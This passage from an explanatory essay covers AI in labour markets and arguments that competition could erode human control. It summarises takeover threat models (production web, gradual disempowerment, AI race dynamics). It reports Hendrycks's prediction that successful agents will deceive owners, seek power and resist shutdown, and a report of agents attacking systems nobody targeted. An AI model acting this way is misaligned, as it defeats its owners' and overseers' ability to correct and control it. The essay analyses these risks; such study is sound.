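Galdin and Silbert used their data from before the change to model the market, then simulated it without written proposals. The simulated employers hired freelancers from the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often, and those from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled to compete on price alone. Average wages in the simulation fell by 5 per cent.

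Freelancers as a group were 4 per cent worse off, even though they no longer spent any time on proposals. Employers gained less than 1 per cent, because lower wages roughly made up for the lower ability of the workers they hired. The market's total value to freelancers and employers fell by 1 per cent. The loss was larger for the most able freelancers, while the least able gained.

In the real market, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion, price bids or wages after the tool arrived. The simulation removes the signal completely, but tailoring still had some influence on callbacks on the site. Employers also turned to other information, and the correlation between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which reflects past work on the site, rose by 22 per cent.

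Reputation may not be able to replace a good proposal as a sign of ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics account for only about 3 per cent of the differences in freelancers' ability. Employers could therefore fill as many jobs as before, at the same wages, but with less suitable people. The steady rate of job completion is some evidence against this, though a freelancer can complete a job without doing it well. Newcomers probably lose the most from the change because they have no reputation on the site.

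The evidence of a race is therefore strongest for tailoring as a signal. Individual freelancers had a reason to use the tool, but their combined use made tailoring less valuable. Freelancers as a group ended up worse off in the simulation, but this has not been observed in the market's wages or hiring.

### When help with writing adds information

AI can also make applicants' writing clearer, which helps employers judge them. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports a trial with nearly half a million people in an online labour market. Those who received algorithmic help with their CVs were 8 per cent more likely to find work, and the researchers found no evidence that employers had lost a useful signal. The algorithm mainly corrected spelling and grammar. A clear description of someone's experience is useful to an employer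 even if it took no effort to write, whereas much of a tailored letter's value comes from the effort behind it.

The trial doesn't show what would happen if everyone had the same help. If the number of jobs is fixed, some of the extra jobs that the assisted applicants got would otherwise have gone to other people. Part of the 8 per cent would then disappear once everyone had a corrected CV.

AI may also improve parts of an application that recruiters care little about. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), an item in a Shanghai university's newsletter, describes two experiments by economists at Tilburg University. Recruiters from large Dutch companies assessed letters by jobseekers with or without access to ChatGPT. The AI improved the letters but not the applicants' chances of getting a job. It mostly polished generic passages, while the recruiters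 cared about personal motivation and clear writing. The economists warn that applicants could still be matched less well to jobs if everyone used AI. On Freelancer.com, freelancers who spent longer editing the AI's draft won more offers, though they may also have picked the jobs that suited them best.

### Job posts that waste applicants' time

AI can also make job posts a less reliable sign that an employer intends to hire. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) describes an experiment in an online labour market in which a random selection of employers could have AI write the first draft of a job post. These employers were 19 per cent more likely to post a job and spent 44 per cent less time writing, but the number of matches didn't rise. The additional posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring.

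An earlier draft, Wiles and Horton (2024), in *More, but Worse*, gives figures that help explain this. Employers with the AI drafts were 20 per cent more likely to post, each post drew 5 per cent more applications, and the chance that it led to a hire was 18 per cent lower. For illustration, suppose that 100 posts would normally attract ten applications each and lead to 40 hires:

| | Without AI drafts | With AI drafts |
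|---|---|---|
| **Job posts** | 100 | 120 |
| **Applications** | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| **Hires** | 40 | 39 |

Jobseekers send 26 per cent more applications but get no more jobs. Before AI, they could judge from a job post whether an employer was serious about hiring. MIT Sloan reports that AI-written posts were all about the same length, and that the ones employers had spent the least time on attracted more applicants.

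Wiles and Horton estimate that, per job post, jobseekers lost about six times the value of the time employers saved.

Because employers were chosen at random to get the drafts, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations. But it shows an externality rather than a race. The employers weren't trying to get ahead of each other, and those with AI drafts saved time. The harm fell on the applicants, as it did on the neighbours above the café terrace. It could turn into a race if serious employers had to spend more to set themselves apart.

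### Automated applications and automated screening

Cui and colleagues cite a 2025 LinkedIn figure that applications on the site had risen by 45 per cent in a year. Many people attribute the rise to AI. If the number of vacancies stayed the same, the average application became 31 per cent less likely to succeed. People who need a job then have to send more applications to have the same chance as before, which lowers everyone else's chances further. The figure is consistent with applicants competing by sending more applications, though a weaker job market would also make people apply more often.

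Employers respond to large numbers of applicants with automation of their own. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment in which four engineering jobs advertised on LinkedIn drew 4,323 applicants. An AI system interviewed 1,108 of them, and some of the recruiters received its reports before choosing whom to invite to an interview with a manager.

An AI interview takes up the applicant's time but almost none of the employer's, so employers have little reason to limit how many they ask for, as with AI-written job posts. If applicants then used agents to answer the questions, the interview would lose its value as a signal, as the tailored proposal did. Both sides would be paying for software, and employers would know no more about the applicants than before. This is conjecture for now, since the research on proposals and job posts doesn't cover a market in which both sides have automated.

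Automated hiring may also discourage some jobseekers from taking part. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, in which participation was about a quarter lower among those who learned that AI would match them with employers than among those who expected a human to do it or received no information. Fewer applicants would mean less competition for those who remain, but employers might lose good candidates.

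Applicants who stay may return to signals that take time. Kessler, whom Fortune (2026) interviewed about the decline of cover letters, expects them to meet a firm's staff in person, for example over coffee. AI can't do this for them, and they can't spend the same hour with another firm. These meetings could take up all the time that AI saves on letters, just as contestants make more effort when each unit of effort becomes easier. They also favour people who live nearby or already know someone at the firm.

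A small charge could preserve the signal with less waste. Emma Wiles suggests to MIT Sloan that employers might pay 10 cents or a dollar to post a job, which would put off those with little intention of hiring. The website would receive the dollar, so it wouldn't be wasted like an hour spent over coffee. Charging applicants would be harder to justify, since a dollar matters more to someone without a job. Freelancer.com instead limits bids, and users who don't pay get six a month. They have to save them for the jobs they want most, even if AI can write a proposal in seconds. But the site also sells plans with up to 100 bids a month, which weakens the signal from anyone willing to pay.

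## The argument that competition could erode human control

People who compete through AI agents can lose money and time. Several researchers argue that they could also lose control over decisions, because an owner who insists on approving an agent's actions is slower than a rival who doesn't. Owners might all prefer to keep the final say and still give it up, even if every agent does exactly as it is told.

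Suppose both café owners review their agents' plans before anything changes, and each would pay 20 a day to keep that control. An agent that can act without waiting for review fills last-minute tables and wins 30 a day from the café across the street if that café's owner still reviews plans. If both owners review, each has an income of 300 and control worth 20, or 320 in total. If only one stops, that owner has 330 and the other has 270 + 20 = 290. If both stop, each has 300. Stopping is the dominant strategy because each owner does better by stopping whatever the other does. But when both stop, each is 20 worse off than if both had kept reviewing, even though their incomes are still 300.

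The result depends on how the two figures compare. If reviewing cost each owner only 10 a day in lost business, both would keep reviewing. Much of the disagreement about human control is about how much human checks cost.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) tells several versions of a story in which AI leads to human extinction, though no single person, firm or AI system causes it. In the first version, software companies sell an assistant that advises managers and then replaces them. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms make deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. Eventually mines, builders, factories and utilities form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

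People have little reason to object at first. Goods are very cheap and displaced workers get generous retirement packages, so nobody can prove any harm in court. Human-run banks are too slow for the web's transactions, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what the firms are doing. In the end the firms use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

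In another version of the scenario, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate instead of being left behind. Some governments then demand detailed reports from the firms, but others loosen their rules to attract them, and the stricter countries have to loosen theirs too or fall behind. Brandeis described American states loosening their rules in the same way to attract corporations.

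The ending is the same in each version. Critch calls the production web a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each step. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Similarly, correcting or shutting down one firm's AI wouldn't stop the production web, because competitors would take over that firm's business. Critch therefore wants to reduce the pressure to compete as well as improve the agents.

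### Selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) compares the process to evolution. Natural selection needs only that individuals differ, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems can meet all three conditions, since firms use different systems, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers copy what works for their rivals.

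In Hendrycks's hypothetical story, a firm checks an agent's work carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, it drops the checks to save time. It then gives the agent vaguer tasks, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to do this lose out to firms that do.

A clean record is weak evidence that an AI agent doesn't make rare mistakes. An agent that makes a ruinous mistake on one day in 1,000 has a 69 per cent chance of getting through a year without one. A firm that stops checking its agent's work after a good year may therefore be taking a risk it doesn't know about.

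Hendrycks also expects agents with weaker rules to do better. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and sometimes more. This agent is still obedient, because its owner chose the instruction. But Hendrycks also predicts that the most successful agents will deceive their owners, seek power and resist being switched off. This is less certain, because owners choose which agents to use and have good reason to avoid disloyal ones. He answers that an agent can also spread by merely appearing useful. In Anthropic's Project Deal, participants hardly noticed when an agent got them worse prices, although that agent was weak rather than deceptive.

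### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from firms to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because neither can function without people's work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and have less influence on what firms produce.

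In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have little influence over the economy's direction. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so many people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

Governments could change in a similar way. A state funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. It also needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with today's "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. Automated security forces would remove another check on such a government.

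Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Until now, an idea that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems create and spread ideas among themselves, harmful ideas could survive without human followers.

These institutions may fail to correct each other, even if every AI system does what it is told. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion.

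### How well the evidence supports each step

| Step in the argument | Evidence by 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Human checks slow firms down** | Strong where speed decides who wins, as on stock exchanges |
| **Firms that keep the checks lose business** | Strong on stock exchanges, untested in most industries |
| **Owners give up more control than they would like** | Mainly what AI developers say about their own race |
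| **Institutions that need people less also serve them less** | An analogy with oil-rich states |
| **People can't reverse the change** | None, since this is extrapolation |

No person could have approved an order in time to win one of the London share races. But a trading firm can still decide in advance how much its software may buy or lose. People can give up individual decisions and still control the rules, provided they understand the system well enough to set sensible rules. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if people also lose control of the rules.

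Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide job losses, so there is little sign so far of economies that don't need people. The analogy with oil also has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in who pays for them. But Norway still needs its people to work and serve in its army, so it doesn't fully test whether those institutions would survive if the state no longer needed people.

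*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for all assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. A crisis could interrupt that progress. For instance, automated firms would lose their customers if most people lost their income. The production web avoids this problem only because its firms can do without human customers, and no existing group of firms can.

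### A race that sacrifices precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competitors can abandon precautions that they would all rather keep. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is their "enmity", or how much they mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

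Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, both know these figures, and enmity is 0.5. If both take full precautions, the stronger team wins safely and gets 1, while the weaker gets 0.5. But the weaker team could win by reducing its precautions to just under 0.8, which would be worth almost 0.8 to it. The stronger team then has to reduce its precautions slightly to stay ahead, the weaker team reduces its precautions again, and so on.

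The teams stop cutting precautions when the stronger team's are at 0.4 and the weaker team's are at 0.2. To win from there, the weaker team would have to go below 0.2, which would make its expected payoff less than 0.2. If it loses, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The stronger team wins, as it would have done without the race, but the chance of disaster is now 60 per cent. The teams' expected payoffs are 0.4 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0.5.

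In general, the winner's level of precaution is

s = lead / e,

up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.4 instead of 0.2 would cut the risk of disaster to 20 per cent. So would reducing enmity to 0.25. If the teams were equally capable, they would take no precautions at all.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive the risk before anyone knows how capable the teams will turn out to be. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, their formulas give these results:

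| What teams know about capabilities | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing, even about their own** | 0% | 60% |
| **Only their own** | 56% | 72% |
| **Everyone's** | 42% | 67% |

Extra competitors raise the risk in all three cases. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that information can raise it too, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks than a team without that information.

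The model covers a single race with one winner, and it assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and can lose customers over an unsafe one. The teams in the model also consider only their own payoffs, so the harm a disaster would do to everyone else does not affect their choices.

### AI developers in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the race model, in which a team's precautions depend on its lead.

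In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, can make AI's risks more acute. Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe, but he now thinks that investment in safety is not enough without a slowdown.

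Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Amodei wants a slowdown because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to target. He proposes that developers first give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary. The last and hardest step would be to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

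Amodei's rivals supported parts of his plan. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators. Amodei had asked for exemptions from competition law so that developers could coordinate, but Altman said there was no need to wait for them before starting work. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent evaluators but warned against leaving AI in the hands of a few companies. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added, according to Outlook India, that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. If so, companies would keep racing to develop new capabilities even while withholding them from the public.

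Other people doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In the race model's example, mutual restraint raises the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the other team's from 0.2 to 0.5, so both benefit, though the leader gains more. A leader's self-interest is therefore a good reason for somebody else to set the terms, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea.

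Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

These events are the best evidence that competitors can feel forced to take more risk than they want, but most of that evidence is what companies say. Their actions give mixed evidence. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI had paused training of its newest model for a little over two weeks before releasing it. A leading developer can evidently withstand a short pause on its own, but nobody has tested whether one could withstand a six-month pause.

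### Rules from owners and voters

Carl Shulman, who co-developed the race model, doubts that competition would bring about Critch's catastrophe if AI systems were loyal. In a discussion of Critch's story, he argued that a few governments control most of the AI and computing industries, and that they already regulate companies to prevent harms much less serious than human extinction. In his view, loyal AI advisers would warn these governments of the danger. The governments would be few enough to reach an agreement, and they could pay for safety and still stay ahead of smaller countries.

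Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. This was his personal judgement, and no data exist to check it against. In his story, the danger grows too slowly to trigger an emergency meeting, while people enjoy cheap goods.

Governments can act most easily while they still depend on people's taxes, labour and votes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for signs that this dependence is weakening. Statisticians could track AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These measures would at least show whether the later developments the argument predicts are happening.

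### Customers who punish unreliable agents

Competition can also protect human checks, because a firm whose agent makes expensive mistakes loses money and customers. Suppose a daily check costs a firm $30 and prevents a $5,000 mistake that would otherwise happen on one day in 100. The check saves the firm $50 a day on average, so the firm keeps it. A rival that drops the check to be faster will do worse.

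If the mistake costs the firm only 1,000 and other people 4,000, the check saves the firm just 10 a day. The firm drops it, although it saves the firm and others 50 a day in total. Critch similarly predicts that firms will deploy AI systems once they are reliable enough to benefit the firm, which may not be reliable enough for society. A law that made firms pay for all the damage would restore their reason to check, but it would work less well for a disaster so large that the firm couldn't pay.

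### What it costs to stay in control

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked Critch why firms run by loyal agents would stop benefiting their shareholders. A loyal automated chief executive could compete as hard as any other and then give the proceeds to the owners. If people were running out of food or oxygen, it would put its effort into securing more.

Critch replied that the board would meet the automated chief executive regularly at first, but would later find that the meetings slowed the company down and tell the chief executive to carry on without them. Every board would wish that the others would stop doing this. Christiano considers a system misaligned if it keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants, and he sees preventing that as the purpose of alignment research. But better alignment may not be enough, since Sourbut and colleagues proved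 in Lemma 2 that principals can lose almost everything even when their agents are perfectly loyal.

Christiano also thinks that looking after people costs too little to decide who wins. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one owner reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, that owner's share of the world's wealth falls by about 31 per cent after the economy grows 10,000-fold. Christiano roughly estimated a fall of half, but under either figure the owner can still compete.

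This calculation treats human control as an expense. It is less reassuring if control slows a firm down and the fastest competitor wins everything, as in the races to trade at out-of-date share prices. Christiano's argument is therefore weakest there and strongest in industries where many firms can survive side by side.

### Agreements between agents

Christiano expects people, or loyal machines acting for them, to look for treaties that would prevent the worst conflicts. An economic argument for this comes from Ronald Coase, who pointed out in 1960 that if bargaining took no time or money and everyone's rights were clear, people would agree on whatever gave them the most in total and compensate each other as necessary. Bargaining among many people takes a lot of both. A group of 1,000 translators contains 499,500 pairs, far too many for each pair to negotiate in person, but their agents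 could exchange proposals overnight.

Easier negotiation doesn't make anyone keep a promise, however. If the two café agents agree on early closing, each owner can still earn 50 a day more by breaking the agreement. In the experiments with AI agents, talking helped the agents in the fishing simulation, but one of the vending machine agents soon broke their price agreement.

A deposit could make the cafés' agreement hold. Suppose each owner leaves money with a bank, which pays the neighbour 60 from it for each day the owner stays open late. If café B closes early, café A earns 300 by closing early and 350 − 60 = 290 by staying open late. If B stays open late, A earns 220 + 60 = 280 by closing early and 270 by staying open late, since the two payments cancel out. Each owner now earns more by closing early, whatever the other does. Agents could negotiate many such contracts and monitor them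 cheaply.

The bank has to know whether a café was open, which is easy to see from the street, but it is much harder to see whether an owner reads an agent's plans before approving them. Independent evaluators could provide this kind of information about AI developers, so Amodei's first step might make the second enforceable. In the race model, knowing that a rival is close can make a team take more risks, which suggests that evaluators should report on each developer's precautions but not its capabilities.

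Software also lets people make a kind of promise they couldn't otherwise make, because they can show each other its code. Each café owner could use a program that closes the café early only if the other café's program is identical, and otherwise keeps it open late. If both owners choose this program, both earn 300, without needing a bank or a court to hold them to it. An owner who switches to a program that always keeps the café open late gets 270, because the neighbour's program then keeps the other café open late too.

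This works only if the published program is the one that runs and the owner can't later replace it. Today's language models also don't have readable rules, so confirming that two copies are identical wouldn't reveal what either would do in a new situation. A contract with deposits is more practical where outsiders can observe the result.

Larger groups also have the problem that a firm often does best when the others hold back and it doesn't, as in the automation model. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes that temptation, because a firm that refuses to sign faces an unrestricted race. But it also lets a single firm block the agreement or demand a lot in return for signing.

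The same tools would help sellers to collude. With deposits, the two cafés could agree not to cut prices just as easily as they could agree not to open late, and their customers would pay more. Competition law would have to distinguish agreements that protect the public from those that exploit it, and an agent's loyalty to its owner would not help with this. Some people affected by an agreement, such as the neighbours above the café terrace, have no agent in the negotiation. Even people with an agent need something to offer in return, and workers whose labour is no longer needed would have very little.
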